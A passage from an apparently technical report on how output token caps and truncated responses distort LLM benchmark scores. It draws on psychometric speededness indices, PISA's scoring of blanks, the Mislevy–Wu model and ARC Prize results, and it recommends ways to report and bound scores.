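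A high cap adds fewer tokens than its size suggests, because a response that ends by itself does not use the extra allowance. When Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the mean length rose only from 290.4 to 293.3. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, one of them from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The extra tokens come from responses that never end. If 1% of responses run to a cap of 131,072 tokens, they add about 1,300 tokens to the average per question.

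Evaluators also need to limit the truncation rate they will accept. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks by comparing models' scores on public and fresh questions, counts a rerun as adequate if at most 1% of responses hit the cap. The right limit depends on how far apart the models' scores are. When truncated responses score zero, the truncation rate is the largest number of points that a higher cap could add. A 1% rate couldn't reverse the order of two models ten points apart, but it could if they were half a point apart.

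### Recording every stop reason

Verma asks evaluators to publish each score with the cap, the distribution of actual response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap, and the software's stopping conditions. For a reasoning model, the record should also split the tokens between reasoning and answer where the format allows it. Saving the stop reasons takes almost no effort, and they are hard to reconstruct later.

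*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) planned for 1,400 responses from five models under a 1,000-token cap, but its scripts did not log stop reasons. The researchers later looked for responses without closing punctuation and found 110. Missing punctuation is an unreliable sign of a cut-off response, since a finished response can end in a table or a line of code, and the cap can cut a response off just after a full stop. They concluded that only a rerun with logged stop reasons and a much higher cap could rule out an effect on their results.

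A response that was cut off can still yield a readable answer. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a model that graded search results hit its cap in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the software extracted verdicts from the truncated responses without an error. The researchers excluded that whole condition. In Nie and colleagues' run at 512 tokens, nearly a third of truncated responses were even marked correct.

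### Testing whether truncation changes the result

The truncation rate alone therefore does not show how far the cap moved a score. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, multiply it by the difference in pass rates:

$$D = r\,(p_{\text{trunc}} - p_{\text{fin}})$$

Here $r$ is the truncation rate, and $p_{\text{trunc}}$ and $p_{\text{fin}}$ are the pass rates of truncated and finished responses. They flag any result where $D$ is 0.04 or more in either direction. Splitting accuracy into finished and truncated parts shows that $D$ is all-items accuracy minus finished-only accuracy. In the earlier example with 20 truncated responses out of 100, $D$ is 0.20 × (0 − 0.75) = −0.15, which is 60% minus 75%.

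Wang and colleagues applied the rule to nine models on four kinds of task: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following constraints, and staying truthful under user pressure. Of the 36 model-task combinations, 35 passed. They also applied the rule to five other models and found caps that were too small. After they raised the caps for two reasoning models and corrected a scoring fault, the number of flagged results fell from eight to three out of twenty. On the user-pressure task, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the old cap in 95.7% of its responses and the new cap of 24,287 tokens in 8.1%. On the constraint task, it still hit the cap in 48.5% of its responses, with a $D$ of −0.22.

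The threshold of 0.04 comes from that study and is small compared with the uncertainty in the researchers' estimates of question difficulty. A closer comparison would need a smaller threshold. The rule also works poorly when accuracy is low. Suppose a model finishes 65% of its responses, gets 10% of those right, and gets no credit for the rest. Then $D$ is −0.035, which passes even though 35% of the responses hit the cap.

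The product, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative upper bound on the effect of truncation, is an upper bound only if the truncated responses, given more tokens, would pass no more often than the finished ones. That is likely when long responses are a sign of hard questions, but not when the finished responses are mostly quick failures. A safer upper bound is $r(1 - p_{\text{trunc}})$, which assumes that every truncated failure would have passed with more tokens. In the low-accuracy example, it is 0.35.

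An average over the whole benchmark can hide the effect here too. In the lognormal example, suppose 90% of finished responses to the short questions and 50% of those to the long questions are correct, and truncated responses score zero. $D$ is then −0.037 for the whole benchmark and −0.13 for the long questions, and only the latter would trigger the flag.

### Completion rules and error ratios from exams

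Testing specialists who had only marked answer sheets to work from devised several statistics for the same purpose. Jurich traces their history and notes that they share the assumption that time pressure shows only as blanks at the end of the test. This assumption fails when people hurry and guess. *Test Speededness Under Number-Right Scoring*, a study of an English-language exam, notes that the traditional procedures assume scoring instructions that discourage guessing, and tries two indices based on item response theory instead. The assumption about blanks is more realistic for a model that does not know its cap than for a student, because the cap does not make the model hurry. However, the separate limit on each question causes other problems.

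Under the best-known rule, Frances Swineford's, a test counts as unspeeded if every test taker reaches at least 75% of the items and at least 80% of test takers reach all of them. Swineford called these thresholds arbitrary. Cintron dates such rules to at least 1949 and finds them still in use. Bontempo and Julian (1997) report in *Assessing Speededness in Variable-Length Computer Adaptive Testing* that examiners who know only how many people finished sometimes instead require 95% to finish.

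Under an output cap, the model starts every question, so the share of items reached is always 100%. The evaluator can count completed responses instead, but then the thresholds no longer make sense. One truncated response among 1,000 makes a model a non-finisher under the 80% condition, while the 75% condition allows a quarter of its responses to be truncated. Applying the 80% threshold to responses does not help, because the lognormal benchmark would pass with 96% of its responses complete.

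Bontempo and Julian found a similar masking effect in the American licensing exam for nurses, which ends early for candidates who are clearly above or below the pass mark. Only about 3% of candidates ran out of time, because more than half received the shortest version. They estimated from the working speeds of 86,005 candidates that 63% would have finished a full-length exam of 265 items within the limit.

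Harold Gulliksen's statistic compares how much test takers differ in unfinished items with how much they differ in total errors. If $W$ is a test taker's number of wrong answers and $U$ the number of items not reached, the total is $E = W + U$, and the index is a ratio of standard deviations:

$$\frac{S_U}{S_E}, \qquad S_E^2 = S_W^2 + S_U^2 + 2\,r_{WU}\,S_W S_U$$

The correlation between $W$ and $U$ is $r_{WU}$. In a pure power test nobody leaves an item unreached, so the ratio is 0. In a pure speed test nobody gets an item wrong, so it is 1. Gulliksen took values below 0.10 to mean that a test mainly measures power. Richard Stafford's speededness quotient, from 1971, is simpler. It is the share of all lost marks that come from unreached items:

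$$SQ = \frac{\sum U}{\sum E}$$

For models, $U$ becomes the number of truncated responses that scored zero. Here are four invented models on 100 questions:

| Model | Wrong ($W$) | Truncated ($U$) | Total ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| D | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Gulliksen's ratio is 9.35/4.33, or 2.16, which is outside the range the definition seems to allow. The models that reason longest make fewer mistakes and hit the cap more often, so $W$ and $U$ are negatively correlated, and total errors vary less than either part. Gulliksen also suggested checking $S_W/S_E$, but it is 1.29 here, so one ratio indicates a speed test and the other a power test. A worse fault for this purpose is that if the cap cut off exactly 30 responses from every model, $S_U$ would be zero and the test would look unspeeded. The formula still works with a limit on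 each question, but it is a poor way to check whether a cap affects the scores.

Stafford's quotient carries over better. It is 40/130, or 0.31, for the four models together, and 0.63 for model D alone. It can be calculated for a single model, and it gives the largest share of the lost marks that a higher cap could recover. It does not measure how many marks were lost to the cap. A model with two truncated responses and one wrong answer has a quotient of 0.67, while a model with 20 truncated responses and 60 wrong answers has a quotient of 0.25, although the second may have lost far more marks to the cap.

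### Comparing timed and untimed scores

Cronbach and Warrington (1951) proposed a more direct index, $\tau$ (tau). It needs two equivalent versions of a test, A and B, and the same people take both with a time limit ($t$) and with ample time ($p$, for power):

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{r_{A_tB_p}\; r_{A_pB_t}}{r_{A_tB_t}\; r_{A_pB_p}}$$

Each $r$ is a correlation between two sets of scores. The numerator multiplies the correlations between timed and untimed scores. The denominator multiplies the correlations between scores taken under the same conditions, which show the most the two versions could agree. If the limit does not change anyone's standing, the two products are equal and $\tau$ is 0. If same-condition scores correlate at 0.90 and timed scores correlate with untimed ones at 0.72, $\tau$ is 1 − 0.518/0.810, or 0.36. About a third of the reliable differences in the untimed scores then could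 not be predicted from the timed ones.

Few examiners used the index, because it requires people to take so many tests. It is practical with models, because an evaluator can run the whole benchmark under two caps and split the questions into halves A and B. The two scores in each correlation then come from different questions, which avoids the objection that Davidson and Carroll raised to the coloured-pencil experiment.

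The formula for $\tau$ is the same when the limit applies to each question, but it still requires enough models to give stable correlations. $\tau$ also detects only changes in the models' relative standing, so it stays at zero if a cap lowers every model's score by ten points. Measuring that loss requires a full cap experiment.

In a 1975 paper summarised in *An Annotated Bibliography of Studies of Test Speededness* (Donlon, 1980), Donlon suggested another index, the average extra time that non-finishers need as a percentage of the time limit. The same index works for output caps, with tokens in place of minutes. For the long questions in the lognormal example, it is about 26,000/32,768, or 79%. Unlike the truncation rate, it indicates roughly how far the cap would have to rise, but measuring it requires letting the truncated responses continue past the cap.

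### Unequal effects on different groups

A time limit can affect one group of test takers more than another, which testing specialists call differential speededness. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair* describes two experiments by Steinmayr and Spinath in which men scored higher than women on numerical reasoning under a strict limit. The gap disappeared when the limit was relaxed. They suggested that the women had left fewer items blank rather than become more accurate.

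The equivalent check for models is to compare truncation rates across the models or conditions in the study. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of text formatting, capped every model's responses at 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit that cap in 12% to 13% of its responses, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini's responses were two to three times as long as the other models' responses to the same prompts.

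The groups can also be languages or sets of questions. In the study that did not log its stop reasons, about 70% of the suspected truncations were in Norwegian text, which tends to need more tokens than English for the same content. Any comparison of response lengths between the two languages would therefore partly reflect the cap. In *CleanScore*, one small model still hit the cap on 12 of 600 items (2%) after the rerun. Eleven of those were fresh questions, so the cap mainly lowered the score on fresh questions, which the audit was meant to compare with the score on public ones.

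Unequal completion is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the comparison is biased. Donlon summarises a 1972 experiment in which Evans and Reilly found that the American law school admission test was slightly more speeded for candidates at predominantly Black test centres that charged no fee than for those at regular centres. Reducing the time pressure raised scores in both groups but helped neither group more than the other. An evaluator who finds unequal truncation should compute $D$ for each group and, if the values differ, rerun the truncated questions with more tokens.

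### Repetition that a larger cap does not cure

A high truncation rate can come from looping rather than from a cap that is too low. Wang and colleagues flagged one result out of 36, from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which hit the cap in 22.9% of its responses to harmful requests because it got stuck adding accent marks to its text. Its $D$ was −0.10, and a higher cap would only have produced more accent marks. *LatentMD* likewise found responses in which Gemini repeated a single character until it reached the limit.

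Such loops are a known weakness of reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that repetition became less severe as training data improved and models grew, but returned with reasoning models. It suggests that their training text encourages loops because it is full of backtracking and second thoughts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of whole statements, and finds that statement loops are much more common in reasoning models than in others. In its explanation, the model attends mostly to recent tokens and a few fixed ones, so once the recent text repeats, another repetition is the most likely continuation. The loop usually follows a burst of sentences that reconsider earlier steps.

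An evaluator should sort truncated responses by type before raising the cap, because the remedy depends on the type. Searching the last few thousand tokens for repeated passages finds exact loops but misses cases where the model keeps rewording the same failed idea. For those, rerunning a sample of responses with twice the token limit is more informative. *Know When to Stop* cites evidence that reasoning models often loop at low temperatures, where there is little randomness in the choice of tokens, so an evaluator who removes randomness to make runs repeatable may get more loops.

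In some runs, some truncated responses are stuck and others are merely long. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, raising the cap twice reduced a problem-solving model's truncation rate from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The researchers concluded that truncation reflected the difficulty of the problems at least as much as the budget. The higher caps clearly helped many responses finish, but the figures don't show whether the remaining 31% were stuck or just needed more room.

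### Early stops and guesses that leave nothing to count

The opposite error is to trust a truncation rate of zero. A response can end by itself, with a normal stop reason, and still be incomplete. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests a program that shortens answers by adjusting a model's choice of tokens. In a check of 4,724 choices by one model, the program changed only eight, each time replacing the next word with the token that ends the response. Those eight changes removed 26% of the text. For all 192 first answers in the final test, the output was the opening of the answer the model would otherwise have given. An evaluator who counts stop reasons would classify all these shortened answers as complete.

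Exams have the same blind spot, and response times helped researchers to see into it. In 1995, Deborah Schnipke studied 7,218 people taking a computerised section of the Graduate Record Examinations. As Jurich recounts, Swineford's rule classed the test as essentially unspeeded. Yet on a few items as many as 20% of the test takers answered too fast to have considered the question, and their answers were right about as often as random choices would be. Schnipke and David Scrams turned this into a statistical model in 1997. *Testing the Within State Distribution in Mixture Models* describes it as having two states, rapid guessing and ordinary work. In general form, the distribution of times $t$ on item $j$ is:

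$$f_j(t) = \pi_j\, g_j(t) + (1 - \pi_j)\, h_j(t)$$

Here $g_j$ is the distribution of times for rapid guesses, $h_j$ is the distribution for people who work on the item, and $\pi_j$ is the share of responses that are guesses. Because the distributions overlap, some individual responses will inevitably be misclassified. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about how to set a cutoff (*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, 2026).

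The model treats each item separately, so it still works for output caps when response length replaces time. But a short response can mean something different. Nemotron-4B's short responses to hard problems were 88% correct, so they were efficient solutions, and its failures were among the long responses. An evaluator should therefore call short responses guesses only if their accuracy is close to chance. On questions with free-form answers, where chance is near zero, a short wrong answer could be a guess or an honest mistake, and length alone can't show which.

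Hurrying is a concern mainly when the model is told its budget. Bontempo and Julian measured hurrying among 303 nursing candidates who had long exams and nearly ran out of time. On average, the candidates spent 18.6 seconds less per item on the last 50 items than on the first 60, after adjusting for how long each item usually takes. The same comparison would work for a model that answers many questions under one shared countdown. Where each question has its own cap, the evaluator can rerun a sample of questions without mentioning the budget, or at a higher effort setting. If accuracy rises and no answers were cut off in either run, the first score was limited by how briefly the model worked.

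## Scoring and reporting answers that were cut off

An evaluator must decide how to score each truncated response. If working within the token budget is part of the ability being measured, the response scores zero. If the evaluator wants to measure what the model could solve with ample tokens, the correct score is unknown because the model never gave an answer. Each scoring rule is then either a guess about that answer or a way to avoid guessing.

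### What each rule assumes

The model in the earlier example attempted 100 questions, got 60 right and 20 wrong, and hit the cap on the other 20. Here we also assume that each question has four options. The last column gives the error in estimating the score the model would get with ample tokens.

| Rule | Assumption about the 20 unseen answers | Score | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | All wrong | 60% | Too low |
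| Give credit for chance | One in four right | 65% | Usually too low |
| Leave out | Right as often as the finished ones | 75% | Usually too high |
| Report bounds | None | 60% to 80% | None, but the range may be wide |
| Rerun with a higher cap | None, if the responses now finish | Measured | Depends on the rerun |

Counting truncated responses as wrong lowers scores most for models that reason at length, so two equally able models can score several points apart.

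Excluding cut-off responses usually overestimates a model's ability, because they tend to come from hard questions, but it underestimates ability if the finished responses are mostly quick failures. It also means that models may be scored on different questions. One model's 75% may come from the 80 easiest questions and another's from all 100, and the percentages alone don't show the difference.

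In 1974 Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the American testing organisation ETS, proposed giving students chance-level credit for items they had seen and skipped. As Robitzsch describes the rule, a blank on an item with $K$ options earns $1/K$ of a mark, which is what a random guess would earn on average. A blank on an open question earns nothing, because nobody can guess the answer.

For a truncated response, the rule assumes that the unfinished reasoning was worth no more than a blind guess. That is usually too harsh, though it can be too generous on questions whose wrong options are designed to attract plausible mistakes. On benchmarks with free-form answers, the rule is the same as scoring zero. It also made little difference in PISA 2018, where Robitzsch found that it moved countries' mathematics means by no more than about one point on average, compared with counting blanks as wrong.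 Students left only 2.3% of the multiple-choice items blank, against 12.3% of the open ones.

Bounds need only arithmetic. If a model gets $C$ of $N$ questions right and $U$ responses have no answer, then:

$$\frac{C}{N} \le \text{accuracy} \le \frac{C+U}{N}$$

The lower bound counts every missing answer as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. The range between them covers what the missing answers might have been. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions.

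Rerunning truncated responses replaces the guess about their accuracy with a measurement, but retrying under the same cap can mislead. Suppose the 20 truncated responses come from a fault that strikes one attempt in five at random, whatever the question. If the evaluator retries each of them until it finishes, about 75% will be right and the score will rise from 60% to 75%. That matches the finished-only accuracy, which describes a model without the fault, but users would still encounter the fault in about one response in five. The rerun should therefore raise the cap, and the evaluator should publish the first score as well. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* treats failed requests similarly. Its main scores use first attempts only, and its follow-up study reports retries separately.

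An evaluator can get around an unreliable server by sending the failed questions to another provider that hosts the same model. However, the new provider may run different software, which can change the responses. If the evaluator reruns only the failed questions there, the final score mixes two configurations.

### PISA's change in 2015

Until 2015, PISA scored not-reached items as wrong. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) describes the new rule. PISA still counts omitted items as wrong, but it treats not-reached items, the blanks at the end of each one-hour session, as if it had never given them to the student, so they don't affect its estimates of item difficulty.

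Sample data from one country show the difference between unreached and skipped items. Of 857 students who had an item called "Running Time" in their test, 2 did not reach it, 8 skipped it, 403 answered wrongly and 444 answered correctly. PISA counts the skips as wrong but excludes the two students who did not reach the item, so the proportion correct is 444 out of 855, or 51.9%. The treatment of skipped items can matter far more. On "Population Pyramids", which allows half marks, 227 of 847 students left the item blank and then answered a later one. The average score is 46% when those students are given zeros, and would be 62% if they were excluded.

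The not-reached items still affect a student's estimated ability, though less directly. PISA combines the student's answers with a regression that predicts ability from background information, and the number of not-reached items is one of the predictors. With that predictor alone, the regression would be:

$$\theta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 Z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Z_i$ is the share of items that student $i$ did not reach, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ are constants estimated from the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of ability that $Z_i$ does not predict. If students who run out of time also do worse on the items they reach, $\gamma_1$ is negative and their ability estimates fall. But the adjustment can use only information from the answered items, which is why a similar predictor often failed to bring estimates closer to target ability in Tijmstra and Bolsinova's simulation.

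The change mattered most for countries with many slow students. In the 2018 mathematics data that Robitzsch reanalysed, Sweden had the largest share of not-reached items, at 5.9%. Sweden's mean score was 491.8 when every blank counted as wrong and 499.7 under the 2015 rule.

This precedent does not support leaving truncated responses out, because PISA sets aside only questions that the student never started, and under an output cap the model starts every question. A truncated response is closer to an omitted item, which PISA still counts as wrong. The predictor is also hard to apply to models, because estimating $\gamma_1$ takes many test takers and a benchmark may have only a dozen models.

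### Why researchers disagree about blanks

Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier want to go further than PISA did and separate ability from habits such as working slowly or skipping items. They consider comparisons between countries unfair while scores mix the two. Freie Universität Berlin adds that separating them would also allow more targeted help for students.

The models they favour assume latent ignorability. Each student has an ability and a separate tendency to respond, and among students who match on both, those who left an item blank would have got it right as often as those who answered it. If that is true, a model that estimates both traits can leave the blanks out without bias, while counting them as wrong makes students look less able than they are. Several published simulations had found this downward bias.

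Robitzsch replies that the result of those simulations was built into their design, because blanks were generated without regard to whether the simulated student would have answered correctly. Robitzsch thinks real blanks are rarely like this, since students mostly skip questions they can't answer. The opposite extreme is to assume that every skipped question would have been answered incorrectly. Robitzsch simulated both cases with 1,500 test takers and 20 items. The table shows the error in mean ability when 10% of answers were missing, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

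| How the blanks arose | Counted as wrong | Left out | Model with a tendency to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the answer would have been wrong | about 0 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| As latent ignorability assumes | −0.14 | +0.04 | about 0 |

Each method works when its assumption holds, and the two methods produce errors of similar size when their assumptions fail. In the cases between the two extremes, counting blanks as wrong gave means that were too low, and modeling students' tendency to respond gave means that were too high. A simulation therefore can't settle how PISA should score its blanks, because that depends on why students leave them, which has to be studied with real data.

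### The Mislevy–Wu model

The psychometricians Robert Mislevy and Pao-Kuei Wu proposed a model that contains both treatments as special cases. It keeps the two-parameter model for the answers and adds an equation for whether a person answers at all:

$$P(R_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \beta_j - \delta_j X_{ij})}}$$

$R_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ answers item $j$ and 0 if they leave it blank. $\xi_i$ (xi) is the person's tendency to respond, and $\beta_j$ measures how readily people leave the item blank. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the person's answer is right, or would have been right, and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\delta_j$ (delta) links $R_{ij}$ to $X_{ij}$. This link makes the missingness non-ignorable, meaning that a blank is evidence about whether the answer would have been right.

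If $\delta_j$ is 0, the unseen answer drops out of the equation and the model reduces to latent ignorability. If it is −10, people who would be right almost always answer, so a blank must hide a wrong answer, and the model reduces to counting blanks as wrong. Values in between give partial credit, which Bayes' theorem determines:

$$P(X = 1 \mid \text{blank}) = \frac{P(\text{blank} \mid X = 1)\,P(X = 1)}{P(\text{blank} \mid X = 1)\,P(X = 1) + P(\text{blank} \mid X = 0)\,P(X = 0)}$$

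Suppose that a person has a 50% chance of getting an item right and that $\xi_i - \beta_j$ is 1, so when they would be wrong, they answer 73% of the time.

| $\delta_j$ | Chance of answering if they would be right | Chance that a blank hides a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% |
| −0.48 | 81% | 41% |
| −2.61 | 97% | 9% |
| −10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The two middle values are Robitzsch's median estimates across PISA countries, −0.48 for multiple-choice items and −2.61 for open ones. A blank was therefore strong evidence that the student did not know the answer to an open item, but much weaker evidence for a multiple-choice item.

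Robitzsch compared the models on the answers of 167,092 students to 70 mathematics items, using a criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. Counting blanks as wrong fitted better than latent ignorability in 35 of the 45 countries. The Mislevy–Wu model fitted best in 44 countries, 39 of them with separate values of $\delta$ for open and multiple-choice items and five with one value for all items. Counting blanks as wrong fitted best only in Malaysia, where students left just 1.2% of the items blank.

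These results weaken the claim that blanks should never count as wrong, but they don't show that blanks always should. They also apply mainly to skipped items, because students left 8.4% of the items blank and failed to reach only 2.4%. Since nobody saw the missing answers, the estimate of $\delta$ depends on how the model represents ability and responding mathematically. Robitzsch thinks model fit should play only a minor part in choosing how to score blanks, and puts more weight on the risk that countries would coach students to skip items.

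How blanks are scored also affects countries with few of them. Irish students left only 5.8% of items blank. Ireland ranked 15th when blanks were counted as wrong, but fell as low as 23rd under some other treatments because countries with more blanks moved up.

An evaluator who reruns a language model on the unanswered questions can use the share of right answers in the rerun instead of assuming a value of $\delta$.

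### ARC Prize's missing answers

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which a solver has to work out the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports tests of two OpenAI reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks in the private test set of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 82% on those. The smaller o4-mini returned answers to 29 and scored 89% on them.

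o3 got 82% of its 37 answers right, or about 30. Its full score would be 30% if all 63 missing answers were wrong and 93% if all were right. o4-mini got 89% of its 29 answers right, or about 26, so its full score lay between 26% and 97%. ARC Prize judged the coverage too low for its leaderboard and published the figures only for transparency. Some months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gave scores for both models at high effort.

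| Model and test | Answers returned | Accuracy of returned answers | Bounds on full score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% to 93% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% to 97% | 58.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 1% to 88% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 2% to 92% | 6.1% |

ARC Prize described the accuracies of the returned answers as, at best, an upper bound on performance at high effort. Arithmetic alone does not support this. The full score is an average of the accuracy on returned tasks and the accuracy on missing ones, weighted by their numbers:

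$$A = \frac{37}{100} \times 0.82 + \frac{63}{100} \times m$$

Here $m$ is the accuracy that o3 would have had on the missing tasks. $A$ is at most 82% only if $m$ is too, so the claim requires that the missing tasks were no easier for the model than the ones it returned. Without that condition, the upper bound on $A$ is 93%.

ARC Prize gave two pieces of evidence for the condition. First, tasks that came back early had higher accuracy than those that came back late, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. If this trend continued, accuracy would have been lower still on tasks that took even longer. Second, models running with less compute had tended to do worse on the tasks that o3 failed to return. This evidence is more direct because it concerns the missing tasks themselves, but ARC Prize did not say how much worse the models did.

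The later scores on ARC-AGI-1 agree with the claim, since both models scored far below their accuracy on returned tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, o3's later score of 6.5% was slightly above the supposed upper bound of 6%. This is weak evidence against the reasoning, because 6% of 15 tasks is about one correct answer. But it shows that accuracy on a small sample of returned answers isn't a firm upper bound, even when the missing tasks are harder.

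The later scores also give a rough estimate of how many of the missing answers would have been correct. If o3 did as well as before on the 37 tasks it had originally answered, it must have solved about 48% of the other 63 to score 60.8%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 46%. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have understated o3's score by about 30 points, and leaving them out would have overstated it by about 21.

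o3 had returned answers to about half of the tasks it could solve (30 of 61) and about a sixth of those it couldn't (7 of 39). In the Mislevy–Wu model, this difference on the logistic scale corresponds to a $\delta$ of about −1.6. Part of that reflects task difficulty, because the calculation treats all tasks as equally hard. Separating out that part requires a model that includes each task's difficulty, and such models can also include response length.

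The stated causes of the gaps were mostly models failing to respond and requests timing out, and did not include an output cap. ARC Prize later explained that its testing software kept one connection open until the whole answer arrived, and that this repeatedly timed out at higher reasoning limits. A timeout works much like an output cap if the model produces tokens at a steady rate, and ARC Prize had found little variation in that rate from task to task. But a failed connection can affect an easy task as well as a hard one, so an evaluator who logs only "no answer" can't tell how much of the gap came from long reasoning and how much from the network.

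ARC Prize treated a smaller set of missing answers differently. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53%. If all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%. That range is narrow enough to separate o3 from o4-mini, which scored 42% at the same effort.

### How evaluators handled truncation in 2026

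Studies from 2026 mostly count truncated responses as wrong, but differ in what else they report. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* treats a response that used up its 32,768-token limit as a failure of the configuration under test, and also reports the share of valid responses. That share matters because each response in the main test had to label 17 statements about one contract, so a single truncated response loses 17 of 2,091 judgments, or 0.8 percentage points.

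In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored truncated answers as zero and excluded results with too many failures. They tested 23 models that explore photographs of real rooms and answer questions about the layout. The six commercial models had a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply and a truncation rate of 0.0% throughout. Several small open-weight models had much higher rates. When truncation or an overfull context affected more than 15% of a model's responses in one setting, Liu and colleagues marked that result, left it out of the ranking and drew no conclusion from it. They kept the model's results in other settings.

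The marks prevent some serious misreadings. Qwen3.5-9B scored 37.9% without images and 15.4% with images from a random walk through the rooms. Truncation affected none of its responses without images and 62.8% of those with them. Without the marks, a reader might conclude that the images led the model to wrong answers.

A fixed limit on the truncation rate is less helpful for results just below it. When Liu and colleagues showed the models the best route through each room, Qwen3.5-4B scored 40.3% with 12.0% of its responses truncated, and it stayed in the ranking because it was under the 15% limit. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 42.7% with no truncation. The two models would have tied if roughly a fifth of Qwen's truncated responses had succeeded with more tokens. The limit is a reasonable guard against the worst cases, but bounds on the scores would have shown that these two models were too close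 to rank.

Their word "truncated" covers responses that hit the output cap, responses that fell into repetition, and requests that timed out. All three leave a question without an answer, so they can share a scoring rule, but a report should give a separate count for each cause.

Another approach is to score the results with and without the truncated responses and check whether the conclusion changes. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* did this for GPT-5's binary additions, where leaving those responses out would raise accuracy by up to 58 points. A model passed a task if it reached 90% accuracy at the largest size tested, with 128 binary digits in each number. No task's pass or fail result changed, because the largest gains came at intermediate sizes.

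The accuracies were less robust. In three of the four input formats, GPT-5's accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew longer, because responses were truncated in the middle of the range. Excluding truncated responses raises accuracy by the truncation rate multiplied by the accuracy of the finished responses. That accuracy can't exceed 1, so the 58-point gain at the worst size means that the cap cut off at least 58% of responses there, although no format had an overall truncation rate above 25%. To see how GPT-5's addition declines with length, a reader would need the truncation rate at every size.

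### What a report should state

A reader can apply any of these rules, or check the one the evaluator chose, if the report gives:

- the output cap, any time limit, the model's effort setting, and whether the model knew its budget;
- the number of questions asked, answered and left unanswered, with separate counts for responses that hit the cap, looped, timed out or failed for another reason;
- all-items accuracy and finished-only accuracy, with the lower and upper bounds on the full score;
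- the rule behind the headline score, including what happens when a truncated response contains a readable answer;
- the truncation rate for each model and for easy and hard questions;
- which responses the evaluator ran again, under what settings, and the score before the rerun.

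## Modelling accuracy, length and unfinished answers together

A reader with those figures can put bounds on a score, but if the cap cut off a quarter of the responses, the bounds are 25 points apart. Narrowing them requires an assumption about how many of the cut-off responses would have been right. The main evidence for that assumption is how long the finished responses were and how often the long ones were right. Several statistical models use this evidence. The oldest describes only how long each test taker spends on each item. Later ones add correctness, the time limit and test takers who give up.

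### A model of response length

In 2006 the psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a lognormal model of the time that test taker $i$ spends on item $j$:

$$\ln T_{ij} = \lambda_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma_j^2)$$

For a language model, $T_{ij}$ is the number of tokens a response would have without a cap. The time intensity $\lambda_j$ is how long the item tends to take, $\tau_i$ is the test taker's speed, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A student who spends two minutes on a long item may be faster than one who spends a minute on a short item, so separating speed from response time requires $\lambda_j$. A speed of 0.3 shortens every response by 26% compared with a speed of zero.

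Suppose that two models take the same benchmark, that $\lambda_j$ is $\ln 8{,}000$ for every question and $\sigma_j$ is 0.7, and that the cap $C$ is 16,384 tokens. Each model's median length is then $8{,}000\,e^{-\tau_i}$, and the earlier lognormal formula gives the share of responses that the cap cuts off:

| | Faster model | Slower model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Median length without a cap | 5,900 | 10,800 |
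| Truncated | 7% | 28% |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 80% | 80% |
| All-items accuracy | 74% | 58% |

The two models are equally accurate when they finish, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from speed.

Estimating speed from finished responses alone would make both models look faster than they are, because the longest responses are missing. The slower model's median would come out at 7,800 tokens instead of 10,800, and the faster model's at 5,300 instead of 5,900, which would shrink the gap in speed from 0.6 to 0.38. Counting each truncated response as 16,384 tokens long reduces the error, but the slower model's median would still be about 9,600.

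### Adding ability

Van der Linden's 2007 hierarchical model joins this equation to an item response model for the answers. As Ulitzsch describes it, the lower level has one equation for whether the answer is right, which depends on ability $\theta_i$, and one for the time taken, which depends on speed $\tau_i$. The upper level describes how ability and speed vary together across test takers, and how difficulty and time intensity vary together across items.

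The upper level lets response times contribute to the ability estimate. If faster test takers in the sample also tend to have higher ability, a slow test taker's estimate falls a little, and it falls more when they have given few answers. If ability and speed are uncorrelated, response times don't affect the estimate.

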